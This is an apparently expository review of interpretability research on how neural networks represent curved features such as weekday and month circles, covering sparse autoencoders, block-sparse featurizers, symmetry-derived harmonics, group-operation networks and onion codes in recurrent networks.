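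Bhalla and colleagues tested nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, age, colour, days and years. For temperature, they used prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and varied the number. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well beyond the number of dimensions that each shape spans, whereas under capture a circle should need only a few latents. The SAEs were therefore diluting the manifolds.

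For example, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit of the year, and so became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. No single latent represented the year, but together the latents preserved its position on the curve. Those positions were very similar across SAEs, even though the individual directions matched poorly. Some of the differences between SAE training runs may therefore come from dividing the same shape in different ways.

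Clustering latents by cosine similarity can miss multidimensional features. For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues linked only latents with a cosine of at least 0.5, an angle of at most 60°. Seven directions spaced evenly in a plane are about 51° apart, so they would be linked in a chain, but five are 72° apart and would stay separate. Two perpendicular latents that span a plane have a cosine of 0, so they would not be linked either.

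Bhalla and colleagues propose using the pattern of which latents are active together. They record each latent i as s_i = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, then fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, given all the other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong value of either sign suggests that the two latents belong to the same manifold, because latents can either capture a manifold jointly and fire together, or split it into pieces and fire on different inputs.

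In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this method separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity did not. Applied to a whole SAE, it recovered several known manifolds and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

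### Dictionaries made of blocks

An alternative is to make the dictionary's basic unit a set of several directions. Some papers call such a set a "group" and the resulting networks "group SAEs". A group in this sense is just a block of latents. It is unrelated to symmetry groups and does not describe a transformation of the input.

*Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a post by one of the researchers behind the weekday circles, describes an early attempt. The method divides the latents into blocks of equal size and replaces the usual sparsity penalty with Σ ‖z_g‖₂, the sum of the lengths of the vectors z_g, where z_g lists the strengths of the latents in block g. If only two latents are active, each at strength 1, the penalty is 2 when they are in different blocks but √2 ≈ 1.41 when they share one. Latents that are often active together should therefore end up in the same block.

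The first test used 1,600 ellipses in 200 dimensions, with about 16 present at a time. Blocks of two latents found the right planes, but the two latents in each block learned the same direction. This duplication lowers the penalty, which is 1 for one latent at strength 1 but only 0.71 for two copies at strength 1/2. An extra loss term made the two directions perpendicular, but the SAE still used several blocks for each plane.

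That last problem was unavoidable with this design. Because the strengths could not be negative, a block could reach only the part of the plane between its two directions, which is a quarter of the plane if the directions are perpendicular, so no single block could cover an ellipse centred on zero.

On GPT-2, many of the blocked SAE's latents fired for several neighbouring months, while an ordinary SAE's latents mostly fired for one. The blocked SAE still needed many latents to span the plane of months, and *Negative Results on Group SAEs* concludes that three months of work had produced nothing clearly useful.

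### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, allow negative coordinates. Their block-sparse featurizers limit how many blocks are active, but place no sparsity limit on the coordinates inside an active block. In the Grassmannian version, each block has a matrix D_g whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and the code is

z_g = γ D_gᵀ ψ(x)

where γ is one learned number shared by all blocks. The featurizer keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖, sets the others to zero, and reconstructs the activation as Σ D_g z_g. If a block's plane contains the circle of weekdays, ‖z_g‖ is the same for every day, so one block can stay active for the whole week while its coordinates show which day it is.

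A second version selects blocks in the same way but learns the encoder separately from the decoder. A third version shortens every block by a learned threshold and drops those that reach zero, so the number of active blocks can vary.

Fel and colleagues tested all three on artificial activations built from 128 known features, half of them lines and half curved shapes. They matched each feature to one block and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. The average scores were between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a possible 0.99 or so. An ordinary SAE scored 0.53, even though each feature could be matched to as many latents as it had dimensions.

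The true features of real activations are unknown, so the comparison on them uses the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks reduce the bits needed to specify what is active, since choosing one block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while choosing any three latents out of 3,000 takes about 32. But larger blocks have more coordinates, which take more bits to describe. For DINOv3, a large vision model, blocks of about two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Even blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average. The exact best size is uncertain because description lengths near it differed little.

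Fel and colleagues also applied the method to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of orientations, but the method found one 16-dimensional block that stays active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve makes one full turn, the block's contribution goes once around a loop in one plane, twice in another and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. In a control that replaced the second and third patterns with random noise, each held about 0.04%.

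These results all come from artificial data or vision models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks applied directly to language would be a poor fit, much as an ordinary SAE is for curved features.

### Blocks that split and merge features

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version on a similar set of 128 artificial features. They gave the ordinary SAE a fairer chance by grouping its latents after training according to when they were active. The scores are the average share of a feature's variance that the method recovered:

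| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, individual latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, first grouping method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, second grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks did best. Correlations between features caused errors in the grouping methods but did not affect blocks. Still, 0.77 is well below what Fel and colleagues reported, perhaps because they chose the best settings for each method.

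Much of the loss came from features that the featurizer split between blocks. Each feature was recovered by a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so none was impossible to learn, but many curved features split in some runs and not in others. The split was almost always between two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram compare this with the way SAEs tile a manifold, but the two blocks covered nearly perpendicular parts of the space that the feature spans, rather than neighbouring patches of the curve. Using more or fewer blocks didn't help, and doubling the number of active blocks from four to eight made every feature split.

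A newly proposed selection rule, Tournament Top-K, makes overlapping blocks compete. For each input, the featurizer considers the blocks from longest to shortest. If a block overlaps an accepted block beyond a set threshold, the featurizer skips it and records a win for the accepted block. It stops when it has accepted k blocks. Two blocks that share a feature can no longer reconstruct it together, so each has to learn the whole feature, which makes the blocks more alike. Once their overlap passes a second, higher threshold, the block with more wins keeps the feature permanently. The competition starts only after a warm-up period, because many blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different features.

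On artificial data with correlated features, the new rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. The problem it addresses also occurs in real vision models, where Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were spread over several blocks and had to remove many blocks at once to see the expected effect.

Blocks can also be too large. In the artificial data, one three-dimensional block sometimes held three unrelated one-dimensional features, a combination that the definition of irreducibility excludes. Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions did not solve this, because features settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

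### What a block lacks

Training a block gives a subspace but no rule for how a point in it moves when the input changes. The coordinates within the block are also arbitrary, because for any orthogonal matrix Q, replacing D_g by D_gQᵀ and z_g by Qz_g leaves the reconstruction and the length of z_g unchanged. If a plane holds the four orientations of a dog, the upright dog could be at (1, 0) or at (0.6, 0.8), and turning the photograph anticlockwise could move the point clockwise.

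When a known group acts on the subspace, its matrices specify how a point moves when the input is transformed. For example, if the group consists of quarter-turn rotations, the point for an upright dog determines the points for the other three orientations. A block-sparse featurizer has no such matrices, because its loss has no term that compares an image with its rotated version.

After training, we could look for the missing matrix by recording a block's coordinates before and after a quarter-turn and fitting a matrix that maps the old coordinates to the new ones. For a three-dimensional block, the matrix has only 9 entries. If no matrix fits, the block may hold only part of a feature, or the turn may move the feature into another block, as it would if each orientation had its own block.

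The curve block in InceptionV1 comes closest to having a linear rule for how its activations change when the image is rotated. Turning a drawn curve by an angle t moves the point that represents it around three loops, by t, 2t and 3t. A matrix can produce this movement if the planes containing the loops are independent. This result comes from drawn curves, but the extended hypothesis would require the same matrix to work for every image that activates the block.

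## How symmetry in data and tasks produces circles and harmonics

Rotating a photograph by 90° produces a new input, so we can run a network on both versions and compare the activations. The circles of weekdays and months in language models involve a different kind of group, which permutes concepts. Shifting every month forward by one, for example, turns January into February and December into January. This shift roughly preserves how often each pair of months appears close together in text. January and February appear together about as often as November and December do. The shift can still make a sentence false, since "Christmas is in December" would become "Christmas is in January".

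### From word counts to vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to this regularity. Their proofs concern word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear within a few words of each other. The normalised co-occurrence is

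M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

It is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they appear together three times as often. It lies between −2 and 2.

Karkada and others showed earlier that word2vec, a standard method for training word embeddings, approximately finds vectors whose dot products reproduce M. We can construct such vectors from the eigenvectors of M, the vectors that M only rescales. If v is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, so that Mv = λv, then one coordinate of word i is √λ times the ith entry of v. The words differ most along the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues.

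### Four seasons on a circle

Suppose that the co-occurrence of two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year, with the value 1 for a season and itself, 0.4 for neighbours and 0 for opposites:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry going to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Shifting a list of four numbers and then multiplying by M gives the same result as multiplying first and then shifting, so the shift maps the eigenvectors for any one eigenvalue to one another. The eigenvectors therefore follow the irreps of C4, which earlier described a dog in four orientations:

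- (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.8.
- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have eigenvalue 1.
- (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. Scaling the others to length 1 and multiplying by √λ leaves three coordinates:

| Season | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
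|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.71 | −0.22 |

The seasons lie on a circle in the first two coordinates, which hold 91% of the variance. The small alternating coordinate raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers have found the same shape in language models' representations of the months of the year.

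Moving on by one season rotates the circle by 90° and flips the sign of the alternating coordinate. A single matrix does this for all four seasons, as in the extended linear representation hypothesis. With so few vectors, the existence of such a matrix means little by itself, but the symmetry in the statistics also makes the matrix preserve lengths and angles.

The co-occurrence values determine the size of each pattern that symmetry allows. The circle dominates only because neighbouring seasons appear together more often than opposite ones. If neighbours had the value −0.4 instead of 0.4, the alternating pattern would have the eigenvalue 1.8, and the seasons would differ mainly along a line with winter and summer at one end and spring and autumn at the other.

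### Months, years and places

The same argument for twelve months gives five planes and one line on which the months alternate between two points. In the nth plane, each month is 30n° further round than the one before, so the points go round n times a year. On Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with their distance in the yearly cycle. For closely spaced points, this makes the radius of the nth circle proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The circle for n = 1 has the largest radius, so a plot of the two main directions shows a plain circle.

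Historical years don't wrap around, so their matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues prove that the coordinates are still waves, but with non-integer frequencies, and that the curve stays open. The measured curve for Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence depends on more than distance in time.

A linear probe can read a date or a latitude from a curved arrangement because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. Adding faster waves improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probe's error that falls as the probe uses more of the main directions.

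Real word counts violate one assumption behind the simplest version of the proof. The dot products of a single set of vectors can't form a matrix with negative eigenvalues, but the co-occurrence matrix of Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues address this by assuming the symmetry separately for the positive and negative parts of the matrix, an assumption that the counts for months and years support. The simpler version still predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves correctly, but usually not their absolute size.

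### Deleting the evidence about months

If the circle came only from months appearing near one another, deleting those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the matrix. They set all entries for pairs of months to 0, the value they would have if months appeared together only by chance.

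The vocabulary had 25,000 words and the vectors had 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted entries. (The researchers left May out when choosing the directions to plot, because its use as a verb distorts its vector.) A model with 25,000 dimensions could store every entry of the matrix separately, including the zeros, but a model with 1,000 can keep only the strongest patterns, which involve many words at once.

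The proposed explanation is that the time of year is a latent variable, one that never appears in the counts but influences them. "Ski" is more common in text about winter, and "beach" in text about summer. Suppose that each seasonal word i has its own peak time t_i, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P_i (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is largest at 0 and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently once we fix the time of year, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the gap t_i − t_j. The matrix for all seasonal words is then circulant, and its largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words. Deleting the pairs of months changes only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words it hardly affects the main eigenvectors.

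Karkada and colleagues checked this with a much smaller matrix that contained only the months and ten seasonal words. With the entries for pairs of months still at zero, the ten words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Filtering out text that mentions several months would therefore probably not stop a model from learning the circle.

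### Theorems and observations

For word embeddings, the argument relies on the measured symmetry of the counts and on the claim that word2vec reproduces M, which is an approximation with theoretical support. Given both, the waves follow by proof.

The proof doesn't cover the activations of large language models. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B and found similar shapes for months, years and US states. They suggest that such models first learn simple statistics, like how often two words appear together, and build on them later. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the shapes survive the rest of training.

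A theory that gives each word one vector can't describe how context changes a word's representation. When Gemma receives only the word "May", its activation stays away from the circle in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", this distortion fades in later layers. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) also point out in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* that the origin of a shape doesn't establish its use.

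### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result from cyclic shifts to any finite group and to many continuous ones. Suppose a group acts on a set of words, and M has the same entry for gx and gy as for x and y, for every group element g. As with the seasons, multiplying by M then commutes with the group's action, so each group element maps an eigenvector of M to an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If exactly one group element takes any given word to any other, the coordinates of the words are entries of the group's irreps, each scaled by the square root of an eigenvalue. An irrep of dimension d gives eigenvalues that occur at least d times, which is why sines and cosines come in pairs of equal size.

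Storan and colleagues tested this on months, musical chords and objects in the night sky. They aligned each prediction with the measured vectors by a rotation or reflection, then calculated the average cosine between predicted and measured positions:

| Source of the vectors | Group | Average cosine | Average cosine with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in Wikipedia text | 12 shifts | 0.96 | 0.35 |
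| Chords in Bach's chorales | 24 transpositions and inversions | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords in ChordBERT's activations | the same | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Sky objects in four astronomy books | rotations of a sphere | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Sky objects in Mistral Large 2's activations | the same | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The chord test is the most informative about the general theory, because its group isn't commutative. Transposition moves each of the 24 major and minor triads up by some number of semitones, and inversion turns a triad's intervals upside down, which exchanges major and minor. Together these operations form the dihedral group D12. Storan and colleagues counted which chords appear near one another in 371 chorales. They then replaced each set of entries in M that D12 symmetry requires to be equal with the set's average. The resulting matrix had 19 free numbers and explained 82% of the variance in M (R²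 = 0.822). Requiring only transposition symmetry explained 83%, but needed 26 free numbers.

The theory predicts two circles of equal radius in each plane, one for major chords and one for minor chords. In the strongest plane, each semitone step moves a chord 150° around its circle. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the plane contains the circle of fifths. The cosine of 0.98 is for this plane, and the next two planes scored 0.94 and 0.80.

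These cosines are less impressive than they look because Storan and colleagues calculated the word vectors from the eigenvectors of M, rather than training them, and estimated the prediction from the same matrix. For months and chords, a high cosine therefore mostly confirms that M is close to symmetric. A better test used some chorales to predict the vectors calculated from others. With 12 chorales, the symmetric version reached a cosine of 0.89 on the held-out music, while the matrix without symmetry needed about 50 to do as well.

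### Waves on the celestial sphere

The sky test began with a puzzling result from Berdnikov and Liokumovich. When prompts asked language models which stars and constellations were near one another, the models' activations for 188 of them were arranged on a sphere. A rotation about the line through a star and the sphere's center leaves the star in place, so many rotations take one star to another, and the theory needs a version for this case. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the coordinates are spherical harmonics, the counterparts on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. Degree 1 has the three ordinary coordinates x, y and z, degree 2 has five combinations such as xy and x² − y², and degree 3 has seven.

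A plain sphere would contain only degree-1 harmonics. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and also found the higher degrees, in roughly the predicted order, in five of the seven models. Mixtral 8x22B was borderline, and GPT-OSS-120B had little harmonic structure. The symmetry is far from exact. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects explained about half the variance in the dot products of their activations (R² = 0.49).

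They tested whether text could be the source using four astronomy books with 131,000 words and symbols in total. For the degree-1 harmonics, the mean cosine was 0.55 and the median was 0.68. But they had chosen these four books from 24 because co-occurrence in them correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects. That cosine is the pattern that produces degree 1, so the selection makes a high degree-1 score more likely. Degree 2 is a fairer test, and the books scored only 0.39 on it, just above the shuffled versions' 95th percentile of 0.35.

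In a collection of Wikipedia text 130 times as large, co-occurrence had almost no correlation with position in the sky, partly because names like "peacock" usually mean something else. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books would give a cosine as high as Mistral's 0.92. A large model's training data could easily include that much, but nobody has shown that this text produced Mistral's sphere.

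### Networks trained on a group operation

Irreps also appear when a small network is trained to compute the product ab of two group elements, a and b. The simplest case is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and others examined a network trained to add modulo 113 and found that it used sines and cosines.

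We can illustrate the method with months, numbered from 0 for January to 11 for December. To find the month five months after November, the network represents 10 and 5 as angles of 300° and 150°. It combines their sines and cosines to get those of the sum, 450°, which is equivalent to 90°, the angle for month 3, April. The score for each possible answer c is 2 cos(30° × (10 + 5 − c)). April scores 2, but March and May score 1.73, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding a second frequency, with steps of 150° per month, raises April's total to 4 and lowers the totals for March and May to 0. The highest total for any wrong month is then 2.

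Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised this to any finite group. Their proposed algorithm has these steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for some irrep ρ.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on its diagonal.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when c = ab. For the clock, the matrices are rotations and the trace is the cosine score above.

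Chughtai and colleagues' main example was S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. One trained network used only two irreps, of dimensions 1 and 4. These explained 85% of the variance in its output scores, and deleting the rest left its loss unchanged. Networks trained from other random initializations used other irreps. They conclude that networks share a general method but differ in the particular features they learn.

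### Irreps or cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a different account of the same kind of network, in which a neuron's input weights are nearly constant on cosets and the network finds the product by ruling cosets out. One coset in S5, for example, is the set of 24 reorderings that send the first object to the third place.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the two descriptions are compatible but incomplete. The four-dimensional irrep has five evenly spaced vectors that its matrices permute, just as the group permutes five objects. A neuron that depends on where a permutation sends one of these vectors is built from a single irrep. It is also constant on cosets, because it has the same value for all 24 permutations that send the vector to the same place. This also explains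 why networks learn one of S5's two common four-dimensional irreps much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the irrep learned more often and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. A good explanation should make such a proof shorter than checking every input. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Proofs based on the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the failure can come from how researchers translate the explanation into mathematics. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they understand only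 about half of their networks, even though each has only a few hundred neurons and the task fits in one table.

### Why training finds irreps

These studies analysed networks after training, while He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training leads to irreps in a simplified setting. Their network has two layers and squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU. They also treat training as continuous and use an approximation that holds while the output scores are small. Under these assumptions, for any finite group and almost any random starting point, each neuron's weights converge to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that differs).

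For commutative groups, they also describe how the irrep that is strongest in a neuron at the start comes to dominate it while the others shrink exponentially. Since the starting weights are random, different neurons end up with different irreps, which fits the variation that Chughtai and colleagues saw between runs.

The proof assumes that the network trains on every pair of elements, so it doesn't explain how networks answer correctly for pairs outside the training set. Levine notes that, for ordinary training on other groups, researchers can still only find out which irreps a network uses by inspecting it after training. Which irreps it uses can matter, because two networks with equally low training loss may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

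### Adding harmonics through a training penalty

If symmetric data can produce waves in a network's activations, researchers might also produce them on purpose. Kamai, Bronstein and Perets (2026) tried this in *Inducing Fourier Geometry*, using a model that combines data from six astronomical surveys of stars. They added a penalty that pulls together the activations of stars with similar temperature and surface gravity.

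The penalty should produce waves even though its formula contains none. It is proportional to the squared slope of each coordinate as temperature changes, and another part of the loss keeps the coordinates from shrinking to a constant. Among curves with a fixed variance, slow sine waves have the least total squared slope, and each further coordinate has to be a faster sine wave.

Kamai and colleagues tested how well the difference in temperature alone predicted the dot product of two stars' activations. R² was 0.92 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. When they shuffled the temperatures and gravities among the stars before calculating the penalty, R² fell to 0.39. The penalty didn't include a third property, the star's iron content, and made no difference along it.

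Other predictions from exact symmetry were less successful. As linear probes used more directions, their error fell more slowly than the theory for words predicts for temperature alone, but faster for temperature and gravity together. The predicted frequencies couldn't be tested properly because they depend on similarity falling off exponentially, and here it followed a bell curve.

With the penalty, linear probes improved on every property tested, even with few labelled examples. For the age of a star, probes trained on 50 labelled stars reached an R² of about 0.38, roughly what the model without the penalty achieved with 20,000. Shuffling the labels used in the penalty made the probes worse than using no penalty, so arbitrary smoothing doesn't explain the gain. The gain could still come from smoothness in temperature and gravity, with the waves as a by-product, because none of the experiments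 separates the effect of smoothness from that of the waves.

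## Where the linear assumptions fail

Circular features add and scale like other linear features, but the features in some small networks do not. In other cases the features may be linear, but researchers have drawn doubtful conclusions from their geometry, for example about the space between two known points or the effect of adding a vector.

### Position stored as magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read a list of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 possible tokens, and repeat it. A GRU is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps everything it has read in a single vector, the hidden state. Learned gates control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. The hidden states had between 48 and 1,024 entries,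 and even the smallest networks repeated 95% of the lists without a mistake.

A linear code would give each position in the list its own subspace. The smallest networks instead seem to mark position by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that adds the first token's vector at full size, the second at 0.4 times its size, the third at 0.16 times, and so on. If the tokens are a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the list a, b, b becomes

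(1, 0) + 0.4 (0, 1) + 0.16 (0, 1) = (1, 0.56)

To repeat the list, the model outputs the token with the largest entry, a, and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0.56). It then outputs b and subtracts 0.4 from b's entry, which leaves (0, 0.16), so it outputs b again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the model has to peel off each token to reach the next. The scaling factor must be below 0.5, or the later tokens could together outweigh the current one. With a factor of 0.6, the list a, b, b, b would become (1, 1.18), and the model would wrongly start with b.

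No linear probe can recover the third token of a three-token list from this code. If the third token is b, the second entry of the vector is 0.16, 0.56, 1.16 or 1.56, depending on the first two tokens. If it is a, the second entry is 0, 0.4, 1 or 1.4. In increasing order, the values for a and b alternate, so no single threshold separates them. The first entry doesn't help because the two entries always add up to 1.56. The tokens combine by addition, but the vectors for "b in second place" and "b in third place" share a direction and differ only in length, so lengthening a vector changes the position it represents.

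The toy code also violates the extended hypothesis. Reversing a list is a symmetry, since doing it twice restores the original. Reversal leaves the lists a, a, a and b, b, b the same, so a matrix for reversal would have to leave both (1.56, 0) and (0, 1.56) unchanged, and only the identity matrix does that. But reversing a, b, b changes its vector from (1, 0.56) to (0.16, 1.4). Adding an offset doesn't help, because the map would still fix every point on the line through the two unchanged vectors, and all the code's vectors lie on that line. If each position had its own subspace, a matrix could reverse the list by swapping the subspaces.

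### Evidence for the onion code

To look for separate subspaces in the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned the rotated dimensions to positions in the list. They then copied the dimensions for some positions from one list's hidden state to another's and checked whether the network repeated the mixed list. They also tested for subspaces that each store a pair of neighbouring tokens. For the onion code, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. They replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position, to the hidden state.

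| Entries in the hidden state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column alone is weak evidence for onion codes, because the onion intervention also works on the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks of every size gradually close their gates as they read the list, a pattern that a set of decreasing scales can imitate. The evidence for onion codes in the smallest networks also includes the failure of the other two interventions and the results of probes. In networks with 64 hidden-state entries, a linear probe reached 1% accuracy and a small non-linear network 4%, while a probe that decoded and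 removed one token at a time reached 97%.

A shortage of dimensions is a plausible reason for the difference. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, which are hard to keep apart in 64 dimensions, while an onion code needs only 30 directions, one per token.

This is a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but it may not apply widely. An onion code only gives access to tokens in order, and it depends on the network receiving its own output as input. When Csordás and colleagues removed that feedback, networks with 128 or more entries used a subspace for each position. They did not test transformers, though they suspect that large language models are also under pressure to compress, since they represent so many features in comparatively few dimensions. But a transformer can access earlier tokens through attention, so it has less need to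 pack a whole list into one vector.

Lee and colleagues list onion codes as counterexamples alongside circles and spirals, such as the spirals several language models use to represent numbers in two-digit addition. The circles and spirals are weaker counterexamples because they conflict only with the claim that features are one-dimensional.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

If a model represents the weekdays on a continuous circle, a point between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning, perhaps late on Monday. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the circles they first found had nothing between neighbouring days. To test whether activations could fall in these gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. Activations for the early phrases lay closer to the previous day and those for the late phrases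 closer to the next, as expected if the circle is continuous.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. When they replaced the activation with points along this curve from Monday to Thursday, for example, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, and the probability moved gradually from each day to the next.

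Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, built the same kind of curve and moved the layer 2 activation of the weekday word along it in sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." The later activations and the model's output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28, on and around the ring. In Llama, the effect was weakest in seven regions, one for each day, which extended inwards and outwards like spokes.

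Llama, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL all responded more strongly to small changes in activations between the days of the week than at the days, but the size of the difference depended on the model and the direction of the change. For small steps along the ring of days, the response between days was 3.7 times as strong as at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The response could also change in steps if the later layers sort a continuous input into seven categories, one for each day. Gupta and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations that a model normally produces.

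Their tests of what lies between the days are therefore more informative. If the ring measured time continuously, a full day would span about 51°, and 1 a.m. and 11 p.m. on the same day would be about 47° apart. In sentences that gave a day and a clock time, the clock time moved the activation at most 6.3° from the day's average, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. The shifts went in the direction that Engels and colleagues reported, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

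Gupta and colleagues then used prompts to be completed with an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's activation halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took a direction off the ring from the difference between late and early times. A change of the same size in this direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model evidently has a usable direction for the time of day, but it lies almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

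Points between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more evenly balanced, the activation moved 21–27% closer to the centre along one day's spoke. It did not move around the ring towards the other day, although the two spokes were hard to separate when the days were neighbours. This fits Olah's description of linear features, in which each day has its own ray and length along the ray measures strength.

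### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from where each group changed the activation. A question like "What day is two days after Monday?" involves two days, the day it names and the day the model will answer with. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation where the model gives its answer, at layer 28 of 32. Few layers remain after that, so an activation between those for two answers produces a mixture of their probabilities fairly directly. Many later layers can still amplify or suppress a change made at layer 2.

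The prompts also differ, in that the seven weekdays have 74% of the next-token probability in the arithmetic questions and 2% at the end of the third-person sentences. But the wording can't be the main cause, because when Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the arithmetic questions, moving the named day along its ring at layer 2 again produced steps, while moving the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth change.

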